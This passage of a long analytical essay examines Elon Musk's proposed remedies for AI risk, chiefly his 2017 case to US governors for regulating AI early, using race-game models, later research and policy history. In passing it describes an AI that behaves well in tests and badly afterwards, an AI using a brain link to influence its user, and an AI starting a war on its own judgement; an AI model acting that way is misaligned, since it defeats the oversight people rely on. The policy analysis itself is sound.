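If they are right, the slow part of the system is the person, not the connection. If an AI made a million decisions a second and the person joined to it could consider only one, a perfect link could show the person every decision, but 999,999 would go unexamined. If the AI waited for approval, it would work at human speed and lose to any rival that didn't wait. If it went ahead without approval, the person could see its decisions but would not control them.

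Musk's comparison with the brain suggests that a slow and simple part can apparently set goals for a much cleverer one. The limbic system is simpler than the cortex, yet people use much of their intelligence to get the food, company and status that their instincts make them want. But evolution shaped the two parts together, and neither survives without the other. An AI can run without its human, and it would serve that person's wishes only if its makers had found a way to make it do so, which is the problem of value specification again. If they hadn't, the link might make matters worse, because an AI with its own goals could use it to influence the person.

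A fast link could still make it easier to specify an AI's values, because it could give the AI much better evidence of what people want than typed instructions do. It would also help people keep up with moderately capable systems during a slow takeoff. But it would not protect anyone from a tyrant who had merged with his own AI, and Musk's dates left very little time to develop it. Surgeons first implanted a Neuralink device in a person in January 2024, less than a year before the end of the ten-year limit in his Edge comment.

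### Which remedies fit the classic argument

Of these remedies, only safety research fits the classic argument well. It addresses the two premises that describe unsolved technical problems, and is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow and whether there is one superintelligence or many. Distribution conflicts with the argument because it requires a slow takeoff and AI that obeys its owners, and because it can intensify the race that makes control harder. Merging conflicts with the argument less directly, but it assumes an AI that is safe to connect to a brain.

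Distribution and merging would both be more attractive if safety research had already succeeded, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is worth giving to everyone and might be worth joining. But Musk promised far more money to a laboratory that set out to build AGI than to the researchers trying to work out how to control it. In November 2015 he told Brockman to announce $1 billion for OpenAI, a hundred times what he had given for safety research that January, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The real difference was much smaller, because donors eventually paid only a fraction of the billion and OpenAI spent some of its money on safety.

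## The argument for regulating AI before it does harm

Musk's other remedies were voluntary, so a company that preferred to race could ignore them, but a government can compel such a company to slow down. On 15 July 2017 Musk made his fullest public case for regulation to more than 30 state governors in Providence. He spoke in the last session of their summer meeting, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting*. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, had asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

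The Singju Post's transcript of the whole session matches the shorter one from e-Discovery Team on every step of the argument. It also shows that Musk said the line about the biggest risk to civilisation later, when John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked whether he had understood Musk correctly. Both transcripts have "exposure" to cutting-edge AI, so the "access" that Morris reported is probably a slip.

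### Why waiting for a disaster would be too late

The argument Musk gave Sandoval has five steps.

1. Regulation normally follows harm. Many bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and years later the government sets up an agency.
2. People could live with that delay for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harmed some individuals but not society as a whole.
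3. AI is "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".
4. If governments wait for AI to do its harm, they will therefore act too late.
5. They should regulate it beforehand.

The fourth step depends on a premise that Musk only implied here, that civilisation might never recover from an AI disaster. If small disasters came first, governments could react to those in the usual way and still prevent the large one. His conclusion clearly follows if civilisation could not recover from the first serious disaster, but a small chance of permanent harm is enough. Suppose ten serious accidents happen before a government passes a law, and civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of never recovering from each. The chance that at least one of the ten is permanent is nearly 10 per cent, which is a terrible risk to take by waiting.

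History mostly supports Musk's premise that regulation usually follows harm. Congress strengthened American drug law in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, and it created the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. But there are exceptions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for research that combines DNA from different organisms, although it had harmed nobody.

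Musk had given the governors another exception a few minutes earlier. He said that when cars were new and frightening, many states required somebody with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of each one. He told the story to warn that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody removes them. The story also shows that fear can produce rules without a disaster, and that such rules can be silly.

Musk told Sandoval that people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots killing people in the street. But Hagemann's *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?* (2017), which attacks Musk's proposal, cites a poll in which a significant majority of Americans already supported both national and international regulation of AI.

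The second step is roughly right about the four examples Musk chose, but other technologies have harmed society as a whole. He described one himself later in the session, saying that the price of petrol doesn't include the harm that burning it does to the atmosphere and oceans. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because governments had decades of warning and still acted slowly, but it doesn't weaken his argument.

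Musk did not defend the third step of the argument to Sandoval. The only detailed example he gave the governors that day was the trading system that starts a war, and a civilisation would probably survive that war. A governor who had not read Bostrom had little reason to accept that AI threatened everyone, apart from Musk's word that he had seen the most advanced systems.

The argument also depends on regulation making AI safer. Musk's evidence was the FAA, which he thought even extreme libertarians would want to keep. But flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules to prevent another like it, and Musk argued that AI might not allow this kind of learning. The FAA is evidence that the public accepts regulators in a dangerous industry, but not that a regulator can get the rules right before the first accident.

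### Job losses and the danger to civilisation

Sandoval had asked about jobs, and Musk switched between unemployment and extinction in his answer without saying so. After saying that regulation was urgent, he predicted a lot of job disruption because robots would do everything better than people. He said he wasn't sure what to do about it, and e-Discovery Team notes that the audience laughed. He then said, "This is really the scariest problem to me."

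In that order, "this" most naturally means that robots will outdo people at everything. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* applies the phrase to AI in general, while Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* joins it directly to his warning about civilisation. Musk then argued that competing companies need a regulator to make them check that AI is safe, and immediately said that about 12 per cent of jobs are in transport.

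Unemployment and the danger to civilisation need different policies. Requiring companies to prove that a robot is safe won't save anyone's job, and might speed up the losses, because employers will more readily buy a robot they trust. Governments can also respond to unemployment after it begins, by changing taxes or benefits, so the argument that they must act before the harm occurs applies only to the danger to civilisation.

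### Why companies might need a regulator to slow down

Musk's second argument was that competition forces companies to race to build AI. He said that a competitor "will crush" a company that doesn't, and that shareholders will ask why it isn't going faster. He said regulators could tell "all the teams in the game" to pause and make sure their systems were safe.

A simple game between two firms shows how this could work. Each firm can be careful or go fast. The payoffs in the table are invented, and firm A's are listed first.

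| What the firms do | No regulator | Penalty of 2 for either firm that goes fast | Penalty applies only to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A fast, B careful | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A careful, B fast | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Both fast | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without a regulator, firm A does better by going fast whatever firm B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful. A firm with good intentions can't fix this alone, because it gets only 1 if it is careful while the other goes fast.

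A penalty of 2 on speed makes care the better choice. If B is careful, A now gets 3 for care and 2 for speed. If B is fast, A gets 1 for care and nothing for speed. Both firms choose care, and each gets 3 without incurring the penalty. A company could therefore sincerely ask a government to regulate it.

Any penalty above 1 is enough if the firms expect to incur it. If the regulator catches only two in five offenders, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per offender, which is below 1, so both firms go fast again.

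In the last column, B is outside the regulator's reach. B goes fast because it gets 4 instead of 3 if A is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if A is fast. The penalty still leads A to choose care, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. The regulator has made A lose the race without making B any safer. A's government then has a strong reason to drop the penalty, which would return both firms to 2.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

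Four years before the speech, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had analysed such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

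The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to *μ*, so a large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

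When *μ* is 1 and enmity is full, two teams each choose a safety level of a half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams falls by half, they choose full safety and the danger disappears.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports Musk's claim that competition makes developers less careful, but it doesn't include a regulator. They suggest building trust between teams and merging them, and mention that teams could agree to act more safely than they would out of self-interest. In the model, more teams usually mean more danger, which fits Musk's call for restraints on all developers better than his hope of distributing AI widely.

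Openness can increase the danger. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the danger rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if the teams learn their capabilities, because a team that knows where it stands can judge when cutting corners is worthwhile. A regulator who collected such information might do harm by letting the competitors see it.

### Whether companies really have to race

Musk assumed that companies cannot restrain themselves. The game above rests on the same assumption, because going fast always has the higher payoff. A company might slow down if it expected a disaster to destroy its profits.

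*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can watch each other and change speed at any time.

In the paper's main analysis, where firms respond to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low. When the danger is intermediate, the firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up, even without a regulator. Musk's claim that firms have to race is therefore weakest when the danger is high, as long as the firms recognise that it is.

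But companies may tolerate far more danger than everyone else would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game in which two safe developers earn 59 each, while one who abandons safety against a safe rival earns 121.6 if no disaster strikes. Abandoning safety has the higher expected payoff unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 51 per cent. If both developers are already unsafe, the risk has to exceed about 92 per cent before either gains by being the only one to switch to safety. The game is artificial, but it shows how a risk acceptable to a company could appal the public.

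Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, are more sceptical of regulation. In their model, developers who skip safety work move faster but risk a setback that wipes out all their gains. When skipping it makes them 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, developers choose safety without regulation if the risk of a setback is above about 78 per cent. Below about 33 per cent, going fast gives a better result on average, so regulation would reduce welfare. Regulation helps only between those levels, where all the developers would gain from safety but competition pushes them to skip it.

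But welfare in this model means the average benefit to the developers. A company might reasonably accept a 30 per cent chance of losing its investment to finish a third sooner, but nobody should accept that risk when the loss would be civilisation. The calculation also leaves out the people outside the industry who would die. The model is a good reason not to regulate every AI product as if it threatened humanity, but it is poorly suited to assessing the danger Musk had in mind.

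Fudenberg and Koh also find that a firm is less likely to hold back if its rival can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to the Precipice* found that information could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in its model choose their safety level only once and can't react to cheating. AI companies can change course from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 result probably fits them better. It means a regulator could help even without imposing penalties, by confirming to each company that the other has slowed down.

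### The post on national competition

Musk told the governors that regulation wouldn't drive AI companies to China, just as it hadn't driven Boeing there. Hagemann disagreed, arguing that AI research can move abroad much more easily than most industries because computing power is cheap and available over the internet. Even if Musk was right about relocation, an American regulator had no authority over companies already in China. The writer Martin Ford made a similar objection in Discover that week. He thought Musk's fears were legitimate but concerned the far future, and that the United States must not fall behind China in the meantime.

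Seven weeks later, Musk warned about competition between countries. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that AI was the future of all mankind, according to The Moscow Times' *After Putin's AI Comments, Elon Musk Imagines World War III* (2017). Putin added that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Musk responded on Twitter on 4 September: "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (quoted in Gajanan, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, 2017).

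Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017) reproduces a second post, in which Musk wrote that one of the AIs, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory". This resembles his other stories about systems that pursue a goal by terrible means. He didn't explain why a government would let an AI make that decision, though generals might want a machine's speed if they had only minutes to respond to an attack.

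The posts expose the main weakness in his July argument. If the important competitors are states, no national regulator can slow "all the teams in the game", and each government is in the position of firm A in the last column of the table. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. A government willing to take that risk would probably pressure its own regulator to approve systems quickly.

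A treaty could restore the second column of the table if each side could verify the other's compliance. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, in which case fear of a shared disaster could restrain both even without a treaty. In his posts, Musk describes the problem but proposes neither remedy. National rules are still worth having where the leading developers are all in one country, because they can provide extra time until a foreign rival catches up.

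### Writing rules for an unknown technology

Many of Musk's critics doubted that anyone could write good rules so early. Reason accused him of adopting the precautionary principle, which it summarised as "Never do anything for the first time." It warned that regulators trying to prevent a distant danger would hold back AI that could drive cars and diagnose illness. Hagemann cited a 2016 White House report, which considered machines very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within twenty years.

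Several researchers also thought Musk was much too early. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, told Discover that most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least 50 more years. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that at MIT on 17 July, Rodney Brooks repeated his 2014 complaint that the people issuing such warnings didn't work in AI. Tye Brady, the chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, added that people would always be in charge of their technology, which the classic argument disputes.

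The critics are right that early rules may be bad, but Musk is also right that good rules may come too late. The sociologist David Collingridge described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is difficult.

The best reply is that some useful rules require little knowledge of the final technology. A government can make developers report what they are building, test it for dangerous abilities and disclose accidents, then tighten the rules as it learns more. Musk wanted the regulator to begin by learning about AI. *Eyes on AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes a similar middle position, accepting that fear of extinction doesn't justify regulating all AI development but recommending that somebody monitor scientific discoveries.

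That reply doesn't address Musk's further demand that companies wait until regulators were "convinced that it's safe to proceed". He didn't say what evidence should convince them. If a capable system could behave well during tests and badly afterwards, as Bostrom feared, regulators might never be able to honestly approve it, and careless regulators would approve it wrongly. Musk's rule therefore depends on reliable tests, which is one more reason to fund safety research.

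### Rules that protect established companies

Regulation can also protect large companies from new competitors. If following the rules costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion, but half the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics made this objection again in 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development.

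Musk told the governors that a new company is like a sapling among giant redwoods and needs more protection than they do. AP reports that he also asked some of them to lift laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. Those laws favour existing dealers and have outlasted their purpose because dealers profit from them. Hagemann used Musk's own companies to argue against him, asking whether the world would be better off if SpaceX and Tesla had faced a few more regulatory barriers.

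The best response is to apply the strictest rules only to the most powerful systems. Training one takes enormous computing resources, so a threshold based on computing power or revenue would exempt almost every start-up. The threshold would need regular revision as training became cheaper, and it would miss a small group that had stolen a powerful system. Large companies would still have some advantage because they can afford to lobby over the details, but that disadvantage of regulation would be worth accepting given a danger as grave as the one Musk described.

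### Attention to present harms

The most common complaint that week was that Musk had distracted people from problems AI was already causing. Walsh agreed with him that governments should start regulating AI immediately, but wanted them to regulate "the stupid AI we have today". The problems he listed were biased algorithms, autonomous weapons, the loss of privacy and the distortion of political debate. The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, also thought an obsession with the apocalypse would draw moral energy away from such problems.

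Others pointed to Musk's own cars. Brooks wanted to talk about regulating Tesla's self-driving system. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, contrasting Musk's talk of AI killing people with the death of a person in a self-driving car that Musk had built. This is a fair criticism of Musk's priorities, but it doesn't answer his argument, because a fatal car accident is the kind of harm he said regulators could deal with afterwards.

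Oren Etzioni went furthest in July, when he told Discover that AI needs regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He answered Musk at more length in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017), published in The New York Times on 1 September. He called Musk's view alarmist but acknowledged valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. He proposed that an AI system should be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator, should disclose that it isn't human, and should not keep or reveal confidential information without permission.

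Those are sensible rules for chatbots and trading programs. The first would hold the hedge fund in Musk's war story responsible for what its software did. But that rule works mainly by punishing people after the harm, so it can't deal with a disaster that leaves no court to punish anyone. It also deters only people who foresee the harm, whereas Musk feared developers who were sure they controlled their system.

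Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether concern about existential risk from AI reduces concern about its present harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, they report survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. This is reassuring about public opinion, though a legislature has limited time and may still have to choose between the two. The same tools can also serve both causes, since a regulator who can inspect an AI system for bias is better placed to inspect it for dangerous abilities.

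### Whether lawmakers waited for a disaster

The European Union, California and New York later passed AI laws without an AI catastrophe happening first, contrary to Musk's account of how regulation normally comes about. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the Act came into force in August 2024. It mostly covers present uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but it also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

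Musk was right, however, that companies would resist and that lawmaking would be slow. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that several leading AI companies had opposed. The European Act took more than three years to pass, and neither it nor the Californian law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general model. Fudenberg and Koh write that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies, including Musk, supported slowing development so that safety work could catch up. People in the industry were still looking for a way to slow every company at once, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development.

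## What Musk asked governments to do

Musk said much more about why governments should act early than about what they should do. His request became firmer between 2014 and July 2017, when he asked for an agency that could make companies wait. By September 2018 he had softened it to a committee that might propose rules.

### The MIT remark and the 2015 letter

CSER quotes Musk as saying at MIT in October 2014 that he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He didn't name an agency, a law or a treaty.

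According to the complaint Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024, Altman asked him in early 2015 to help write an open letter to the American government about AI, and the two began looking for signatories. Hassabis heard about it and wrote to Musk in April. Musk replied that good regulation might speed AI up in the long run, because without it an AI might do great harm and governments might then ban the research. This argument differs from the one he gave the governors two years later because it assumes that people survive the first disaster and can respond to it.

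On 24 June Altman emailed Musk a plan for what he called "the regulation letter". The letter may have resembled a blog post from that March, in which Altman proposed that governments monitor progress towards superhuman AI and require safeguards during its development. He wanted to release the letter himself once their new laboratory was running, with a message about the constraints that the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied "Agree on all" to this and the rest of the plan, in an email reproduced by Internal Tech Emails. A month earlier Altman had assured him that the laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

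Nobody seems to have published the letter. OpenAI's launch announcement that December contained no call for regulation, and the surviving emails do not show why the plan lapsed. A public letter would have required Musk and Altman to word their request carefully and defend it. Without one, the main evidence of what Musk requested is his answers in interviews.

### What Hickenlooper and Ducey wanted to know

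After Musk argued generally for regulation in Providence in July 2017, two governors asked him what they should do. Hickenlooper asked how leaders should deal with a problem so large. Musk said the first task was to learn as much as possible and look closely at researchers' progress. He mentioned AlphaGo and robots that had taught themselves to walk within hours, then told his story about the trading system. He did not say what the governors should do after learning this.

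Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations. Higgins quotes him in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* as surprised by the suggestion "to bring regulations before we know what we are dealing with". In The Singju Post's transcript, Ducey also argues by analogy that if he described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He asked what kind of regulation Musk had in mind "beyond slow down".

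Musk said he was asking the government only to set up a standard regulatory agency. It would first "gain insight into the status of AI activity" and, once it understood the situation, make rules to ensure public safety.

This answer gave Ducey much of what he wanted, since rules would come only after the government understood AI. But Musk already assumed the agency would find AI dangerous. He said that once there was awareness, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". He didn't say what should happen if the agency found little to fear.

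Musk also missed a good reply to the analogy. Governments regulated natural gas without banning it. In 1937 a leak that nobody could smell blew up a school in Texas and killed about 300 people, and the state then required suppliers to add an odour to the gas. The rule cost little and let people keep using gas. However, legislators knew what to require because the accident had already happened, and Musk wanted AI rules before any accident had shown what they should require.

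Ducey faced a more ordinary AI accident eight months later, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. He had previously welcomed such tests, but he suspended Uber's in the state about a week after the death. Reacting after the first death was at least workable for a danger of that size.

The governors' reactions to Musk were mixed. Hickenlooper said that "you could have heard a pin drop", while NPR (2017) reports that some politicians there doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. The governors were an odd audience for the request, because they can't create a national agency. Musk spoke only of "the government", which GeekWire specified as the federal government.

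### Aviation and car safety as models

Musk told the governors that being regulated could be "pretty irksome", but that he accepted it in his own businesses. He named the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as regulators for cars, and the FAA for rockets. The FAA was his main example of a regulator that people want to keep.

These regulators work in different ways. The FAA has to approve a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and a federal agency tests some of the cars and can order recalls. For rocket launches, the FAA is mainly concerned with the safety of people not on board, so it may license a rocket that has a fair chance of failing.

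Musk's demand that AI companies wait until regulators were "convinced that it's safe to proceed" resembles the approval process for airliners. The rocket launch licence may be a better model for the danger he feared, because it protects bystanders who never agreed to the risk. But the FAA can estimate where debris would fall when it licenses a launch, whereas nobody had a comparable way to calculate what a superintelligence might do.

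The EPA's experience shows how hard it can be to test software. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and made the cars run cleanly only during the test. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The cheating came to light after researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers planned this deception, whereas Bostrom feared that an AI system might devise one itself. A regulator who relied on scheduled tests would have the same trouble detecting either.

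### Companies that threaten to leave, and rules that never die

Musk expected AI companies, "most of them, not mine", to complain that regulation would stifle innovation. He dismissed the threat that they would move to China, saying that Boeing and the carmakers had not. He made an exception for regulation that was "really overbearing", but said he was only talking about making sure the government was aware of what was going on.

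The comparison with Boeing works for rules about products. An airliner needs the FAA's approval to carry passengers in the United States wherever the manufacturer builds it, so Boeing couldn't escape the rule by moving its factory. A rule about selling AI systems would work similarly. But Musk wanted regulators to step in while companies were still building their systems, and a company could avoid that by moving its research abroad. The American government could still bar it from selling the finished system in the United States. That threat might keep most companies in the country, but a sales ban would come too late if the system was already dangerous in the laboratory.

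Musk's exception also weakens his answer. A company might well stay if it only had to report to the government, but it would probably call the rules overbearing if it had to stop work until regulators were convinced.

Rindels reports in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future* that Musk called for AI regulation and, in the same session, advised pruning other rules. These positions are compatible because a person can want fewer rules in general but more for one unusually dangerous technology. Musk made the same point in Austin the following March, when Big Think quotes him as saying he was "not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight" and thought people should generally keep both to a minimum.

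Musk didn't propose an expiry date or any other form of review for the AI rules themselves. He could have combined the two ideas by proposing that the rules expire after, say, five years unless legislators renewed them. Bad early rules would then have lapsed by default, which would have answered some of Ducey's concern about regulating in ignorance, but companies would also have had a date by which to lobby against renewing good ones.

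### Insight, oversight and the meaning of "pause"

On 2 August 2017, less than three weeks after the governors' meeting, Musk clarified his request on a Tesla earnings call. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) prints his comments in full. He said that any risk to the public "deserves at least insight from the government", and that insight is different from oversight. He wanted the government to understand what was happening before deciding what rules were appropriate.

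Musk added that he was not calling for an end to AI development and complained of "straw man" versions of his view. He thought AI had great benefits and wanted to make sure "we don't do something really dumb". Korosec saw this as an attempt to "dial things back a bit".

In July, however, he had wanted regulators to tell companies to "pause and make sure this is safe", and otherwise to "slow down". e-Discovery Team's transcript also has both phrases. The July and August statements are compatible if he had a three-stage plan in mind.

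1. The government learns what developers are doing, while they carry on as before.
2. It uses what it has learned to write rules.
3. Under those rules, a regulator can hold back a dangerous project until its developers have made it safe.

On this reading, the third stage would give regulators the power to pause AI development. The pause would end once they were satisfied, so it would not stop development permanently. Musk's denial in August was therefore accurate, but it left out the part of his request that would burden companies most. He told Rogan a year later that he had tried for years to convince people to "slow down AI, to regulate AI", so by his own account slowing it down was one of his aims.

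The order is also hard to reconcile with his dates. If Congress had created the agency at the start of 2018, and the agency had spent 18 months learning about AI and two years writing rules, companies would not have had to follow those rules until the middle of 2021. That delay would hardly matter if superintelligence were forty years away, but Musk had told Edge in 2014 that something seriously dangerous might happen within ten years at most. The rules would have arrived a little over three years before the end of that period, assuming that Congress acted at once and nobody challenged the rules in court.

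A government could deal with this by letting the agency halt a project in an emergency while the agency was still learning. Musk didn't ask for this power. To know when to use it, the agency would need some idea of what a dangerous project looks like, which the first stage was meant to find out.

### The letter on autonomous weapons

Later that August, Musk joined a narrower appeal, a letter from founders of AI and robotics companies to a United Nations body. Toby Walsh, the Sydney professor who wanted governments to regulate present-day AI, organised it. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) gives the full text. The convention restricts weapons that do excessive or indiscriminate harm, and its member states had set up a group of experts to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

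The letter warns that such weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare" and let armies fight faster than humans can comprehend. It says despots, terrorists and hackers might misuse the weapons. It asks governments to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid the weapons' destabilising effects, and offers governments technical advice.

It is safer to say that Musk asked governments to find some form of protection, although most people heard that he had called for a ban. The letter he signed does not contain the word "ban", though *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017) presents it as a call for one. Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release, which did ask for a ban.

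Unlike Musk's other requests, the letter concerns narrow AI, which he did not regard as a threat to the species. It is addressed to an existing body that could negotiate an international agreement, whereas he never named a forum for superintelligence. Its signatories also included researchers who disagreed about the danger of superintelligence. Hassabis signed it, although Musk privately feared what Hassabis might do with AGI. Walsh organised the letter, so although Musk was willing to endorse it, he probably would have worded it differently.

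The experts were due to start work on 21 August, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. They met that November, and years of talks followed without a binding treaty. Regulation at the "international level", which Musk had suggested, proved very slow even for a physical weapon that many governments wanted to restrict.

### The proposals of 2018

At SXSW in March 2018, Musk asked for a "public body that has insight and then oversight", as Preliasco quotes him. It would check that "everyone" was developing AI safely. This request was a little more precise than the one he made in Providence, because it gave the body the continuing task of checking how developers work. But "everyone" would include foreign laboratories, armies and anyone with enough computers, and an American public body could inspect only some of them.

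By September he sounded resigned. He told Rogan that his attempts to have AI regulated had been "futile" and that "nobody listened". He had used car safety as one of his models in 2017, but now he cited it as a warning, recalling that the car industry had fought compulsory seat belts for more than a decade even though the evidence for them was unequivocal.

Musk said he had warned everyone he could, including Congress, the governors and President Obama. The Singju Post's transcript garbles the sentence about Obama, but Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan shares "2050 documentary" clip of Elon Musk warning governors* has a clearer version: "I even met with Obama and just for one reason." Musk said Obama had listened. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he made the same claim about the meeting's purpose in 2023. Isaacson's biography dates the meeting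 to May 2015, the month Altman first suggested the laboratory.

These are Musk's own accounts, and he exaggerated at least one detail. He told Rogan he had addressed all 50 governors, but only a little over 30 were there.

Musk told Rogan that he might have failed because politicians didn't understand the danger, thought it was far off, or didn't know what to do about it. He could have done most about the last problem by giving them a detailed proposal. Instead, he told Rogan that the obvious step was a government committee to gain insight, which could later "make maybe some rules or propose some rules". A committee that only proposes rules has much less power than the agency he had described to Ducey.

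### Scherer's agency and the FUTURE of AI Act

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) quotes Musk's MIT remark in its introduction and tries to work out what regulation could look like, in much more detail than Musk gave. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, saw four obstacles to regulating AI in advance: developers need little visible infrastructure, they can build the components of a system separately, they may be scattered across the world, and outsiders may not be able to see what is dangerous about the result. He still thought regulation was possible, partly because large companies were doing more and more AI development.

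Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems. If a certified system harmed somebody, its makers and operators would have limited liability. Those responsible for an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful. Legislators would set the principles, the agency would write the detailed rules, and the courts would decide who was responsible for a particular injury.

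This design gives companies a reason to seek certification without forbidding anything. Suppose an uncertified system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm that reasonable care would not prevent. Strict liability would cost the system's maker $10 million on average. If certification removes that liability and costs $4 million, the company will apply for it.

The incentive fails for the largest disasters. A company with $1 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it has no financial reason to treat a trillion-dollar disaster as worse than a billion-dollar one. Scherer recognised that acting after the harm might not work against a catastrophic risk. His proposal suits self-driving cars and medical software much better than superintelligence.

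The second proposal, the U.S. Congress' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee on AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Legislators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Create Artificial Intelligence Commission*, the committee's members would have come from federal agencies, industry, universities and labour organisations, and would have had 18 months to make recommendations. The committee resembles the one Musk described to Rogan nine months later, but the bill's sponsors mainly wanted to help the industry. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017) says the bill would promote "an enabling environment" for AI's continued development.

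| Question | Musk, 2014–2018 | Scherer, 2016 | FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | AI in general | AI systems, once regulators settle on a definition | AI in general |
| What test of safety? | Regulators must be "convinced" | The agency's certification | None |
| Who decides? | An agency, a public body or a committee | Legislators, a new agency and the courts | The committee only advises |
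| What penalty? | None stated | Strict liability for uncertified systems | None |
| How to bind other countries? | "Maybe" international oversight | Not the aim of this domestic scheme | Not the aim of this domestic bill |

Musk distinguished general AI from narrow AI in 2018, but he never used the distinction to say where regulation should begin. Scherer notes that the field's standard textbook gave eight definitions of AI and that experts had not agreed on one. A regulator that covered everything people call AI would have to supervise spam filters and chess programs, while one that covered only superintelligence would have nothing to supervise until the danger had arrived.

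Musk's vagueness about definitions and tests is understandable, because he was answering questions on a stage and may have thought the agency should work out the details. His vagueness about penalties and foreign competitors is harder to defend, because a regulator that could not punish companies or deal with foreign competitors could not have stopped the race that he said made regulation necessary.

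### Whether Musk changed official policy

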